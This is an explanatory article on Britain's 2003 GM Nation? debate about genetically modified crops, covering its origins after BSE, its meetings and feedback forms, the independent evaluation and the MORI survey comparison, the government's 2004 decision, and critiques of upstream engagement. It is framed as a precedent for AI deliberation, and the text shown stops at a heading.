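# GM Nation?, Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, as a precedent for public deliberation on AI

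## What was GM Nation?, and why did the government hold it?

GM Nation? was a public debate on whether British farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, for sale. The government paid for it, and an independent Steering Board chaired by the lawyer Malcolm Grant ran it. Its public phase lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003. The varieties then under trial in Britain, of maize, beet and oilseed rape, tolerated particular weedkillers, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill the weeds but not the crop. Nobody in Britain was growing them commercially yet, and ministers had promised to hear from the public before deciding whether to allow it. Several hundred meetings took place, and more than 36,000 people sent in a feedback form, most of whom opposed GM crops.

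### BSE, GM food and the loss of trust

*The origins of the debate*, the opening chapter of the official evaluators' book on GM Nation?, says that such an exercise would have been unthinkable in policy circles ten years earlier. Much of the change came from BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. Ministers had assured people for years that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they conceded that the disease had probably passed to humans. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, later blamed government procedures rather than the science, according to *Science and Society* (2003), the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's record of a seminar at Westminster.

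That seminar marked three years since a House of Lords committee had reported a "crisis of trust" in British science policy. The committee made 26 recommendations in its 2000 report, and wanted scientists and officials to work in the open and enter into dialogue with the public about values and ethics as well as facts. It also turned against what scholars call the deficit model. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes this as the view that people disagree with official positions simply because they do not know the technical facts. On that view, the remedy for opposition is more information. But if people object to who profits from a technology, who bears the risk and who controls it, explaining the science will not win them over.

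Some people doubted the new approach. Lord Jenkin, who had chaired the Lords inquiry, warned a seminar that science must not wait for public permission, citing Galileo and Darwin. Bill Durodié of King's College London told the same seminar that this kind of dialogue sidelined expertise and let those in authority deflect blame.

GM food had meanwhile become a second source of distrust. The earliest products, a tomato paste and a cheese, went on sale in the mid-1990s without much controversy, according to the Open University course text *Achieving public dialogue*. Then in 1996 a mix of GM and conventional soya beans arrived from America before the European Union had labelling rules. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food, and activists tore up trial crops. In 1998 a public row broke out over the scientist Arpad Pusztai, who lost his post at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen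 after reporting harm to rats fed GM food. The Royal Society disputed his findings. In June 1998 Prince Charles called for a public debate on whether to allow the crops at all.

Shops acted faster than ministers. Marks & Spencer removed GM ingredients from all its food, and Waitrose and the Co-op promised to do the same for their own brands. The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. Up to a third of people told pollsters in these years that they neither supported nor opposed GM food, so public opinion was less settled than the headlines suggested.

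### From the field trials to a promise

The British government and the industry agreed that companies would not grow GM crops commercially until the results of the farm-scale evaluations were available. These government field trials tested how growing weedkiller-tolerant GM crops affects farmland wildlife. Michael Meacher, the environment minister, announced them in October 1998, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. Researchers sowed half of each field with a GM variety and half with a conventional one, then compared the weeds and small creatures that survived. The science writer John Maddox pointed out in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *FST Journal* (2004) that the trials were not designed to test whether GM crops were toxic to people or yielded more. The trials therefore did not address most of the public argument.

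The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC) addressed that gap. The government had set up this advisory body in June 2000 with Grant as chair and 20 members, including the chairman of Greenpeace UK, a former research director of the drug company AstraZeneca and the chair of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming. Grant recalled that mutual suspicion made the commission almost unworkable at first, but its members agreed on a report, *Crops on Trial*, published on 10 September 2001. FWi's *Farm-scale GM trials not enough* (2001) reported that they wanted the trials to continue but held that any decision on commercial growing must also consider ethical, strategic and economic questions. They also suspected that the trials had "tended to fuel further concerns", according to a press report copied on the anti-GM campaign website GMWatch. They wrote that policy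 should "expose, respect and embrace" differences of view, so they asked for a wider public debate, with regional meetings, that would also cover the future role of GM crops in British farming.

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted in January 2002 that the trial results would not be enough and that there would be a debate, according to Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett* (2002). The government then asked the AEBC how to run one, received its advice by the end of April, and committed to the debate in a letter from Beckett dated 25 July. She promised a "genuine, balanced discussion" and said the government would listen to people's views.

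Beckett split the work into three strands. The Steering Board would hold the public debate. King would lead a review of the science, with a panel that included some non-scientists. The Strategy Unit, a policy team that served the prime minister, would study the economic costs and benefits. Rowe and colleagues reprint the terms of reference for the whole programme. These had four parts: to find out what questions the public had about GM, to answer them with evidence, to give people the chance to debate the matter and reach their own judgement, and to report to the government on how the public's questions had shaped the discussion. None of the four parts included a decision or recommendation by the public.

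In return, ministers made a limited but definite promise. Meacher told the Commons in May 2003 that the debate would help to inform policy on growing GM crops, and that the government would say what it had learned from the debate when it announced future policy (Hansard, 2003). Grant had pressed for such a commitment because people kept asking him, as he toured the country, whether the whole thing was a smokescreen. He also stressed that the debate was not a referendum. He was worried enough about the government's good faith that, when the EU restarted its approvals process in March 2003, three months before the launch, he wrote to Beckett for reassurance.

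### How the debate worked

The Steering Board wanted the public to frame the issue, meaning to decide which questions it included and which it left out. Grant appointed six AEBC members to the Board, along with the director of the Five Year Freeze, which campaigned for a moratorium, and the chairman of the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the industry. A government agency, the Central Office of Information, did much of the day-to-day work.

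The process began in November 2002 with nine foundation workshops around the country. Each brought together 16 to 20 people for about three hours with two moderators. Eight workshops were for people with no active involvement in the GM issue, and the ninth was for people who were already involved. The uninvolved had not thought much about GM; Grant wrote that the Iraq war and Manchester United's home results came well ahead of it. When the moderators asked further, people's concerns were less about the science than about trust and control. They wanted to know who takes the decisions, who controls the technology, and whether shoppers could still buy food without GM ingredients once British farms grew GM crops. The Board built the debate around these questions and passed them on to the other two strands.

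The Board also had to produce something for people to read and watch, and its broad membership made this harder. The scientists wanted statements of fact, others put in statements of opinion, and the Board found no way to weigh the two against each other in the time it had. The negotiation took all the passion out of the resulting booklet, video and CD-ROM, which Grant described as "dull as ditchwater".

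From 3 June anyone could join in at an open meeting. The Board arranged these in three tiers:

- Tier 1 consisted of six launch events, three in England and one each in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. People sat around tables with a facilitator and argued with each other instead of listening to a platform. About 1,000 people came.
- Tier 2 consisted of about 40 meetings, most of which local councils or other large organisations hosted.
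- Tier 3 was whatever people chose to organise for themselves. Greenpeace, the National Farmers' Union, the Women's Institute, Scout groups and village societies all held meetings, and the contractors estimated that there were more than 600.

All the counts of meetings and attendance are rough. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported 675 public meetings, while the Open University text gives a range of 400 to 700. The usual attendance figure of 20,000 is an estimate from the Steering Board's own final report, which the evaluators repeat. A *New Scientist* story, copied in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, gave "at least 8000". The lower figure may come from the feedback forms, since 23 per cent of the people who returned one, or about 8,400, had been to a meeting. Not everyone who goes to a meeting fills in a form, so both figures can be right.

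The debate also had a website, which drew over 24,000 unique visitors, and a feedback form, which people could complete there or on paper. The form contained 13 statements, such as that GM technology served profit more than the public interest, or that GM crops could benefit developing countries. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each on a four-point scale, or ticked "don't know". Two open questions followed, one of which asked under what circumstances, if any, it would be acceptable to grow GM crops in the UK. The Board sent out about 70,000 forms and received 36,557 completed ones, 51 per cent on paper and 49 per cent online, according to the extract from its final report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). (The evaluators give 36,553.) Only a little over 17,000 had arrived by 11 July, according to Hansard (2003), so about half of the total came in at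 the very end. Of the respondents, 22 per cent had not gone to a meeting, visited the website or looked at any of the material, but had got the form from someone else.

People chose for themselves whether to take part in any of these ways, so those with strong views were likely to be over-represented. Grant acknowledged that people who volunteer for such exercises "are not the general public", and that most of the population will not go out for an evening's discussion. The Board therefore set up the narrow-but-deep groups as a check. It recruited 77 people to reflect a broad cross-section of the population and divided them into ten groups, each of which met privately twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members looked into GM crops on their own, using the official material or anything else they could find, and kept a diary of what they read, thought and talked about. They filled in the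 feedback form at the start and again when they came back, so the Board could see whether their views had changed.

These groups were the nearest that GM Nation? came to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to reflect the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, for instance, sets out what the assembly's members thought the government and Parliament should do. The narrow-but-deep groups were not asked for recommendations. They provided a comparison for the open meetings, and their views went into the Board's report alongside transcripts, letters and forms. Small deliberating panels were already familiar in Britain, where 16 citizens had questioned witnesses and written a report on radioactive waste in 1999. The Food Standards Agency planned a citizens' jury on GM food as part of its own contribution to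 the debate, which was estimated to cost £110,000 in total, according to Hansard (2002). The Steering Board instead put most of its effort into involving large numbers of people.

### Money and time

The debate had little money or time. The original budget was £250,000, with a report due by the end of June 2003. In November 2002 eleven advisers who were helping to set up the debate attacked the arrangements in a 19-page paper. They called the sum "derisory" and the process "top-down", the journalist Pat Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?*. Beckett at first refused to give more. By February 2003 she had moved the deadline to the end of September and raised the budget to £500,000, Hagan reported in *UK extends GM crops debate deadline*. Other press reports give different sums, but Grant also remembered the budget doubling. Even so, nothing was left for a systematic evaluation, and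 the evaluators did theirs without payment from the Board. They found that the Board's members had been slow to decide what the debate was for. The evaluators did not receive a list of objectives until after the first workshop had met.

The extra months went mostly into preparation. On 17 July, the day before the public phase closed, an MP asked why the government would end the debate while useful research was still coming through. Elliot Morley, an environment minister, replied that "we do not need a rolling, formal public debate with no end" (Hansard, 2003).

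The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, which oversaw Beckett's department, disagreed with the government on both counts. Its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), published on 20 November as HC 1220, praised an innovative attempt to inform and consult people that had been modestly successful in places, but judged it "an opportunity missed" overall. The science review, the economic study and the results of the farm-scale evaluations had all come out late in the process or after it, so people had debated without the evidence that was supposed to inform them. The debate had also not reached beyond a self-selecting group who already held views on GM. The committee blamed the government for this, because it had provided too little money and set an "absurdly tight" deadline.

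The complaint about the deadline is hard to rebut, since a later debate could have used all three sets of results. Lack of money explains less. More money would have paid for more publicity, which might have drawn in some of the undecided, but open meetings attract people who already care, however well organisers advertise them. Ian Coates, who spoke for the Strategy Unit's study, identified another fault that more money or time would not have fixed. He wrote in the Foundation for Science and Technology's journal that nobody had managed the three strands as one project, so they never fitted together.

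Grant accepted most of the criticism. "I think we ran the debate on empty the whole time," he says in *GM*, a recorded Open University teaching programme. The government disputed that the budget was too small. A week after the committee reported, Morley answered a question from Meacher, who had left the government that year, about whether the Central Office of Information had mismanaged the exercise. Morley told the Commons only that the debate had been "a learning experience for all involved" and that officials were working out the lessons with the Board, according to Hansard (2003). Meacher was harsher in the Open University programme, where he called the funding "cheese-paring" and said that ministers had not wanted too many people to get into the debate. His remark carries some weight because he had been one of those ministers, but he was giving his own reading of their motives.

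## What did the debate find, and did it represent the public?

The Steering Board published its report on 24 September 2003, about ten weeks after the public phase closed. It took no position on whether people were right about GM, even on matters of fact. Instead it drew seven "key messages" from the meetings, letters, forms and discussion groups, which GMWatch reproduced on its website:

1. People are generally uneasy about GM, and their unease extends from food safety and the environment to the politics and business behind the technology.
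2. The more people engage with GM issues, the harder their attitudes and the more intense their concerns.
3. Few people support growing GM crops commercially in the near future.
4. People widely mistrust the government and multinational companies, and many suspected that ministers had already made their decision.
5. People want to know more, from sources they can trust, and want scientists to do more research.
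6. Developing countries have special interests, which people judged by separate arguments.
7. People welcomed and valued the debate.

The Board worded most of these findings as statements about people in general, but most of its evidence came from people who had chosen to take part. As a check, it had also recruited 77 people for the narrow-but-deep groups, and they disagreed with the self-selected participants on some important points.

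### What the feedback forms contained

The Board coded a random sample of 2,045 answers to the form's open question about when growing GM crops would be acceptable. According to the extract in GMWatch, 54 per cent never wanted to see the crops grown in the UK. Another 18 per cent would accept them if they could not contaminate other crops, and 13 per cent thought more research should come first. Only 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances.

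Answers to the 13 fixed statements were just as one-sided. Eight per cent of respondents were happy to eat GM food and 86 per cent were not. The only statement without a clear majority against GM was that some non-food GM crops could have medical benefits. On that, 23 per cent agreed, 41 per cent disagreed and 35 per cent were unsure. The Board also used a statistical method to group people by their answers. It described 47 per cent as "implacably opposed" to GM, 32 per cent as "somewhat opposed" and 12 per cent as having no fixed position.

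Newspapers and campaigners treated these figures as if they came from an opinion poll. The Daily Mail's headline was "9 out of 10 vote no to GM Crops". In *GM crops?*, McCarthy (2003) wrote in The Independent that a GM nation was "precisely what the British people do not want their country to be". Greenpeace, in *The politics of GM in the UK* (2003), reported that 86 per cent of people firmly opposed growing GM crops, but in the Board's report that was the share who were not happy to eat GM food.

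The people who returned forms differed from the population in age and region. About 60 per cent were aged 35 to 64, compared with 39 per cent of the population. The South West supplied 22 per cent of the forms but had 8 per cent of the population, and only 130 forms came from Northern Ireland. But adjusting for age and sex would have changed the results little, because answers differed by only a few points between these groups. Among women, for example, 58 per cent never wanted GM crops, compared with 54 per cent of all respondents. If the forms misrepresented the public, the main reason was that people with strong views were more likely to fill one in, whatever their age or sex.

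### Whether engagement hardened attitudes

Members of the narrow-but-deep groups were much less certain at the start. They said they knew little about GM, and on some issues they felt unable to give an opinion. They worried about health and the environment but were more willing than the active participants to accept that GM might bring benefits.

When they filled in the form again two weeks later, they were more concerned about all the risks most often associated with GM and more doubtful about most of the benefits, but more willing to accept that GM could help medicine and developing countries. They wanted the government to wait for more trials, firm regulation, evidence of benefits to society and trusted answers on health and the environment, but they did not come to share the active participants' unconditional opposition.

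The Board based its second key message largely on this change. Below the message, it wrote only that the groups "suggested" that attitudes harden when people "choose to discover more", but the message itself omits both qualifications.

Seventy-seven people are too few to support such a general conclusion. If six of them changed their answers, a result would move by eight percentage points. Even if the Board had drawn them at random, a result near 50 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Asking the same people twice makes it easier to detect a change, but they had discussed GM in groups of about eight and may have influenced each other.

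According to the *New Scientist* story in GMWatch, the Board reported that between the meetings most members relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties", without checking their accuracy. Rowe and colleagues note that members completed the second form before the second discussion, so any change in their answers reflects only the first discussion and two weeks of reading. The Board also had no comparison group who filled in the form twice without taking part. The results show how these people reacted to the arguments and information around them in the summer of 2003, and different material might have produced different results.

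The Board thought the feedback forms supported its conclusion, because the people with no fixed position had taken the least part in the debate. But someone who already opposes GM crops is more likely to go to a meeting about them, so this pattern could arise even if meetings changed nobody's mind. Other results from the forms fit the Board's conclusion badly. People who had been to GM meetings before the debate held much the same views as people who had not, and so did the 22 per cent who had done nothing except fill in the form. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said their views had stayed the same. Among those who had gone to a GM meeting for the first time, 32 per cent had changed their minds at least a little, but their answers don't show in which direction.

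### The claim that campaigners orchestrated the forms

The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry body whose chairman had sat on the Steering Board, objected that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms. Grant rejected this. If the Council was right, the government should have discounted about 29,000 of the 36,557 forms, leaving about 7,300.

Campaigners encouraged people to take part. *New Scientist* reported that the National Federation of Women's Institutes, among other groups, had urged its members to attend meetings in large numbers, and that observers counted five opponents for every person who supported GM or was neutral. Rowe and colleagues found that a pressure group's website at one stage had the most up-to-date list of local meetings. This evidence doesn't show that campaigners told people what to write on their forms.

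The Board had looked for signs of an organised response. In a random sample of 200 answers to the open question about additional views, it found three that contained the same list of ten questions for the government. That is 1.5 per cent, or about 550 forms if the rest were similar. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be as high as about 4 per cent, still far below 80 per cent. But the check could only detect copied text, so it would have missed people who ticked the boxes as a campaign advised or put a campaign's arguments into their own words.

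The Council's figure may have come from the Board's own report, where the two opposed clusters add up to 79 per cent. This is a guess, but if it is correct, the Council treated opposition as proof of orchestration. About 19,700 respondents said they never wanted GM crops, so if the Council was right, at least 9,000 of the orchestrated forms must have come from people who gave a milder answer. That is possible, because some campaigners wanted a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, but it makes the Council's claim harder to believe.

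Someone would need the original forms to check whether the responses were orchestrated. They could compare the wording of all the open answers, look for batches that arrived together from one address or computer, and match the answers against the instructions that campaign groups gave their members. They would also have to decide what counts as orchestration. The rush of forms in the last week could have come from a campaign's final push or from thousands of people waiting until the deadline.

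Paul Rylott of the Council made a more modest point that does not depend on any of this, which was that "Public meetings do not equal public opinion." Campbell and Townsend made a similar criticism in *Nature* in 2003, arguing that flaws in the debate's method undermined its results. Grove-White replied in the same journal that GM Nation? was deliberation, not research, and should be judged as such. This is a reasonable defence of the meetings, which gave people a chance to argue and learn, but a weaker one of the report, because one of the Board's stated aims was to tell the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views".

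### The independent evaluation

The official evaluators were academics who observed the debate while it was happening. Rowe and colleagues explain that they judged it against three sets of criteria, because the organisers, the participants and outside scholars might each have a different idea of success:

- The Steering Board's own criteria were nine objectives and four indicators of success. The evaluators found most of the objectives too unclear to measure, or uninteresting, such as the objective of providing a report to the government.
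- The participants' criteria came from their answers to open questions about what was good and bad about the events. Many people judged an event by whether they had learnt anything.
- The scholarly criteria came from a framework that Rowe and Frewer had published in 2000. They included whether the participants represented the affected population, whether the organisers were independent, whether the public became involved early enough and whether the exercise influenced policy.

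The evaluators observed eight of the nine foundation workshops, all six launch events, several of the council-run meetings and two of the ten narrow-but-deep groups. They gave participants questionnaires, interviewed Board members, read the minutes and contractors' reports, and followed press and broadcast coverage. Local groups organised most of the debate's meetings, and the evaluators saw few of these.

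The evaluators found that people had enjoyed the workshops and launch events and generally thought the organisers fair and competent. But the participants were not particularly representative of the public and tended to be more negative, or at least less positive, about GM food. Some participants complained that nearly everyone at the launch events opposed GM, so they could not have a proper debate with supporters. The evaluators also called the Board's hurried analysis of its findings "methodologically worrying". *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) attributes some of the debate's faults to shortages of time and money, and others to a lack of expertise in designing such exercises.

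### How the forms compared with a representative survey

The evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI to find out how far the participants differed from the public. Interviewers questioned 1,363 people aged 15 and over in their homes in England, Scotland and Wales between 19 July and 12 September 2003. MORI chose small areas at random, and interviewers called at selected addresses until they had met quotas for sex, age and work status, according to the University of East Anglia's *UEA-MORI Genetically-modified (GM) Food Survey, 2003*. This method is less rigorous than fully random sampling, but unlike the feedback form, it did not depend on people coming forward.

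The survey included statements adapted from the feedback form. The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed with nine of them.

| Statement, shortened | Forms: agree | Forms: disagree | Survey: agree | Survey: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We do not know enough about long-term health effects | 93 | 5 | 85 | 4 |
| Profit drives GM more than the public interest does | 93 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
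| GM crops could harm the environment | 91 | 7 | 63 | 10 |
| It will be hard to keep other crops free of GM | 95 | 5 | 68 | 7 |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13 | 75 | 56 | 17 |
| GM crops could need fewer pesticides and fertilisers | 14 | 71 | 44 | 20 |
| GM crops could provide cheaper food | 14 | 70 | 45 | 23 |
| GM crops could help British farmers compete | 9 | 79 | 31 | 26 |
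| Some non-food GM crops could have medical benefits | 23 | 41 | 41 | 11 |

The two groups largely agreed about the risks. Most people in the survey shared each of the four worries in the table, though the majorities were smaller than among people who filled in the form. The groups disagreed about the benefits. Respondents to the form rejected the idea that GM crops could help developing countries by 75 per cent to 13, while people in the survey accepted it by 56 per cent to 17. Part of the gap in the table comes from the design of the questions, because only people in the survey could answer "neither agree nor disagree". That option would lower the survey's percentages for both agreement and disagreement, but it cannot easily explain why the two groups leaned opposite ways on all five benefits.

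Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that the forms were not fully representative of British opinion, which combined outright opposition with a good deal of ambivalence. In the survey, 56 per cent of people said they had mixed feelings about GM food and only 19 per cent felt well informed about it, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. When asked directly, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. This 36 per cent is not directly comparable with the 54 per cent on the forms who never wanted GM crops, because the survey asked about support for GM food in general, while the form asked people to write down the conditions under which farmers could grow GM crops. Someone who dislikes GM food might still accept the crops under strict conditions.

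The survey supported several of the Board's other findings. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) quotes Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, as saying that the survey broadly matched the Board's conclusions on public concern and the need for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's results indicated. In the survey, 79 per cent of people wanted organisations separate from the government to regulate GM food, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, when MORI put the same question to a smaller sample. The Iraq war had begun in between, so part of the increase may reflect a wider loss of faith in the government.

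The survey also supported the Board's finding that people distrusted the government. Forty-eight per cent did not trust it to tell the truth about GM food, and 30 per cent did. Opinion of the biotechnology industry was evenly divided, with 35 per cent on each side, so distrust of companies was less widespread than the Board's message implied. Seventy-seven per cent thought that exercises like GM Nation? would be useful for other new developments in science and technology (Pidgeon 2004, *Perceptions and Public Policy*), but 59 per cent thought that this one would make no difference because the government had already made up its mind.

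The survey could not directly test whether engagement hardens attitudes, but MORI's earlier polls show that national opinion was softening. Opposition to GM food fell from 56 per cent in February 2003 to 46 per cent in June and 36 per cent in the evaluators' survey, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25 to 39 per cent. Some of the last fall may be due to the evaluators' much longer questionnaire, which could have affected people's answers. The debate probably contributed little to the decline, since 71 per cent of the people surveyed had never heard of it.

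## Did the debate change anything, and was it held too late?

The government responded to GM Nation? on 9 March 2004, when Margaret Beckett told the Commons which GM crops it was willing to let British farmers grow. Her decision on each crop followed the results of the farm-scale evaluations, which scientists had published in October 2003, a month after the Steering Board's report.

### The field trials and the decision

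Farmers sprayed the GM crops in the trials with glyphosate or glufosinate, which kill more kinds of weed than other herbicides. The number of weeds, their weight and the amount of seed they left were between a sixth and a third lower in GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional crops, according to *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity*. The reduction matters because insects and farmland birds feed on the weeds. GM maize, by contrast, had a greater variety of weeds than conventional maize.

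MPs seized on a weakness in the maize result. Farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that leaves little alive and that the EU was phasing out, so the GM crop had done better than a method that would soon be illegal. Independent scientists had reassessed the result in *Nature* and upheld it, but Peter Ainsworth, who chaired the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, objected that they had data from only four half-fields without atrazine or its chemical relatives. Beckett answered that they had looked at about 26 fields under different kinds of management (Hansard, 2004). Her figure may include fields where farmers had used atrazine, so both could be right. If Ainsworth's figure was right, the evidence for the maize was thin. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, nevertheless accepted that growing the GM maize was better for biodiversity than growing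 maize conventionally, in a comment that the Science Media Centre published.

In January 2004, the government's scientific advisers on GM organisms warned that growing the beet and oilseed rape as in the trials would harm weed populations on farmland (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). Beckett took their advice and decided that Britain would oppose growing either crop commercially anywhere in the EU under the weedkiller regime used in the trials.

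Beckett agreed in principle to the maize, a cattle-feed variety called Chardon LL from the German company Bayer CropScience, on two conditions. Farmers would have to manage it as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment. The company would have to monitor changes in weedkiller use on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its EU consent after October 2006. The maize also still needed approval under the laws on seeds and pesticides. Beckett expected rules for keeping GM and other crops apart to be ready before anyone planted the maize, in spring 2005 at the earliest. The GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate neighbouring farmers for losses.

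Her stated reasons were mostly scientific. She saw no scientific case for approving or banning all uses of GM, so each crop needed its own assessment. The economic study had found only small benefits for British farmers from the existing crops, but she thought later ones might help feed people in places with drought or salty soil.

Several MPs asked what the public debate had been for. John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, treated the feedback forms as an opinion poll, saying the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing. He also quoted leaked minutes of a cabinet sub-committee, which had expected the public to be unreceptive and wanted to prepare the ground with key MPs. Diana Organ, a Labour MP, accused the government of ignoring the outcome. Beckett replied that nobody had intended a referendum. She said the debate had explored people's concerns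 and found that they wanted caution, regulation and monitoring, which the government was providing. She also discounted the participants' views by citing an independent evaluation, which had found public concern less deep and widespread than the Board had reported.

### Why nobody planted the maize

Three weeks later Bayer dropped its plans for GM maize in Britain. Bayer CropScience (2004) welcomed the government's approval as confirmation that its maize was safe, but complained that the details of the conditions were still missing and said another "open-ended" delay would make the five-year-old variety "economically non-viable". A company spokesman told reporters that nobody had settled how far the crop had to be from other maize, how much cross-contamination was acceptable or who would be liable for damage. According to eFeedLink (2004), he also said that British demand was "very limited"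 anyway. No other company had permission to grow GM maize in Britain, and the government now thought GM crops were unlikely to be grown there for the "foreseeable future", as CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reported.

The debate was one of the weaker causes of this result. Ministers refused beet and oilseed rape because of the field trials. Most participants in GM Nation? objected to GM crops in general, so their views gave ministers no reason to treat maize differently from beet.

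EU law limited how far the government could have followed the participants' views, even if it had wanted to. Elliot Morley explained in a written answer in Hansard (2004) that member states took the final decisions on commercial approval together. Britain could oppose a crop in Brussels, but Beckett told MPs that it could not lawfully declare a whole region GM-free.

Shops had also removed GM ingredients from their own brands years earlier. When Ainsworth argued that there was no demand for the crops, Beckett agreed that there was little, if any, and asked why anyone then needed to ban them. The physicist Richard Jones thought the market had decided the matter across Europe. "People just didn't buy the stuff," he wrote in the discussion under *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He blamed distrust of how governments and businesses had managed the food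 chain, especially after BSE. His explanation fits food better than cattle feed, since British farmers were already giving their animals imported GM soya.

The best argument that the debate had influence rests on the conditions that so discouraged Bayer. Some participants had worried mainly about contamination of other crops, which rules on separation and liability address. But the AEBC had separately advised the government on keeping crops apart, and the conditions about weedkillers came from the trials. The debate did not delay Bayer either, because it ended before the trials reported and the industry had already agreed to wait for them. It may have made ministers more nervous, although years of hostile headlines had probably already had that effect.

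Rowe and colleagues record that the Steering Board's own test was whether its report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government". Beckett summarised the findings to Parliament, so the report met that test in a weak sense. The government could also claim to have kept its promise that the debate would inform policy, since that promise did not oblige it to act on what people said. But the debate seems to have had little influence on whether farmers could grow these particular crops.

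Levidow (2022) is wary of judging such exercises by their influence on policy. He accepts that the test is valid, but thinks it implies that truly representative participants could guide decisions, and ignores that the government has its own agenda and also answers to an elected parliament. The participants in GM Nation? did not represent the public well, so the government would have had trouble justifying a policy that exactly followed their responses on the forms.

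The debate had a clearer effect on plans for future debates. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, said in 2004 that the government had learnt to hold debates on major technologies "upstream", as new areas of science emerge.

### The argument for upstream engagement

Upstream engagement means involving the public while the aims of research are still open, before products are ready for approval. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, presented it as a new phase in scientists' relations with the public. After a Royal Society report in 1985, scientists had tried to win people over by explaining science to them. After a House of Lords report in 2000, they turned to dialogue through consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries. These usually dealt with particular questions late in a technology's development, and Wilsdon and Willis thought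 the public needed to be involved much earlier.

They argue that a technology is easiest to change when it is young. Companies then invest in one version of it, regulators settle on a way of assessing it, and politicians commit themselves. Each commitment leaves less for a later debate to change. They give the example of electricity. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's early schemes used small generators in homes and offices, but he lost a fight for investment to Nikola Tesla, and anyone who wants to return to local generation now has to contend with a national grid.

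They put the stage when biotechnology was still open to public influence in the late 1970s or early 1980s, about twenty years before the debate. They said perhaps the debate's biggest flaw was that by 2003 the public could no longer influence the direction of GM research or the companies' commitments.

Wilsdon and Willis also wanted engagement to cover questions that a safety assessment leaves out, such as who owns a technology, who benefits from it, what it is for and whether something else would do the job better. People at GM Nation?'s first workshops had raised some of these questions, but by then the answers could change very little. Wilsdon and Willis also criticised the government for never explaining how it would use the findings. They thought ministers had held the debate partly because it was right to ask people and partly to build trust, but saw no sign that ministers expected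 it to improve the decision.

Two other debates give mixed support to Wilsdon and Willis's claim about timing. Public deliberation on human embryo research began with the Warnock Committee in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and many people think it worked better than the handling of GM. That may be partly because embryo research offered obvious benefits to patients, while the early GM crops offered shoppers very little. Plant biotechnology also had an early debate, in 1994, when the Science Museum and a research council held a three-day conference in London. A panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts before an audience of more than 300, but the panel had no clear way of influencing policy, and the row over GM food still broke out a few years later. Wilsdon and Willis reply that the conference relied too heavily on experts and on questions of risk. They may be right, but that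 would mean that holding a debate early is not enough to make it work.

### Wynne's critique

Wilsdon and Willis drew heavily on the work of sociologists at Lancaster University. One of those sociologists, Wynne, was gloomier. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he argued that scientific institutions had renounced the deficit model and then kept reinventing it. Besides attributing opposition to GM crops to ignorance of genetics, they now said that people lacked trust, failed to grasp that science cannot offer certainty, or did not appreciate the benefits. In every version the fault lies with the public, so the institutions never have to ask whether their own conduct gave people reason to distrust them.

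Wynne says there is almost no evidence for the complaint by Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser, that people expect life to be "risk-free". When researchers let people talk in their own words, most assumed that scientists could not foresee everything, but they did not usually conclude that the work should stop. They wanted the authorities to admit what they did not know, plan for surprises, and let others debate the interests and purposes behind an innovation. Officials tended to respond with another risk assessment, which covers only the effects scientists already know to look for. Wynne thinks this response makes people trust officials less.

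This is why he does not expect better timing to solve the problem. The government's ten-year strategy for science, published in 2004, promised upstream debate because public scepticism might otherwise hold new technologies back. It proposed forums on the ethical, health, safety and environmental "impacts" of new science, but not on the purposes of the research. Holding such forums earlier would not widen what people could discuss.

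Beckett's statement fits his description fairly well. When a Labour MP warned her not to ignore public hostility, she replied that the science did not support a complete ban. She addressed the question of control once, when she told Michael Meacher that people who distrust multinational companies should want British universities to do the research instead.

Wynne's account is hard to test because institutions confirm it both when they ignore the public and when they consult people on terms he considers too narrow. He also chooses not to describe the institutions he would prefer. He is right that people care about more than risk, but most of those in the evaluators' survey worried about unknown effects on health, so ministers had good reason to deal with safety.

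Wynne has not changed his mind since. In *How Has Science come to be Recognised and Institutionalised*, slides for a conference in Athens, Wynne (2025) argued that public authorities still question innovations only at the last stage, when regulators assess the risks, while small groups choose in private which research to fund. He names only one law that also covers need, benefits and alternatives, Norway's Gene Technology Act. He puts much of the blame on companies, which now fund and own so much research that he thinks "science and policy" no longer describes how decisions are made.

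### Objections to starting early

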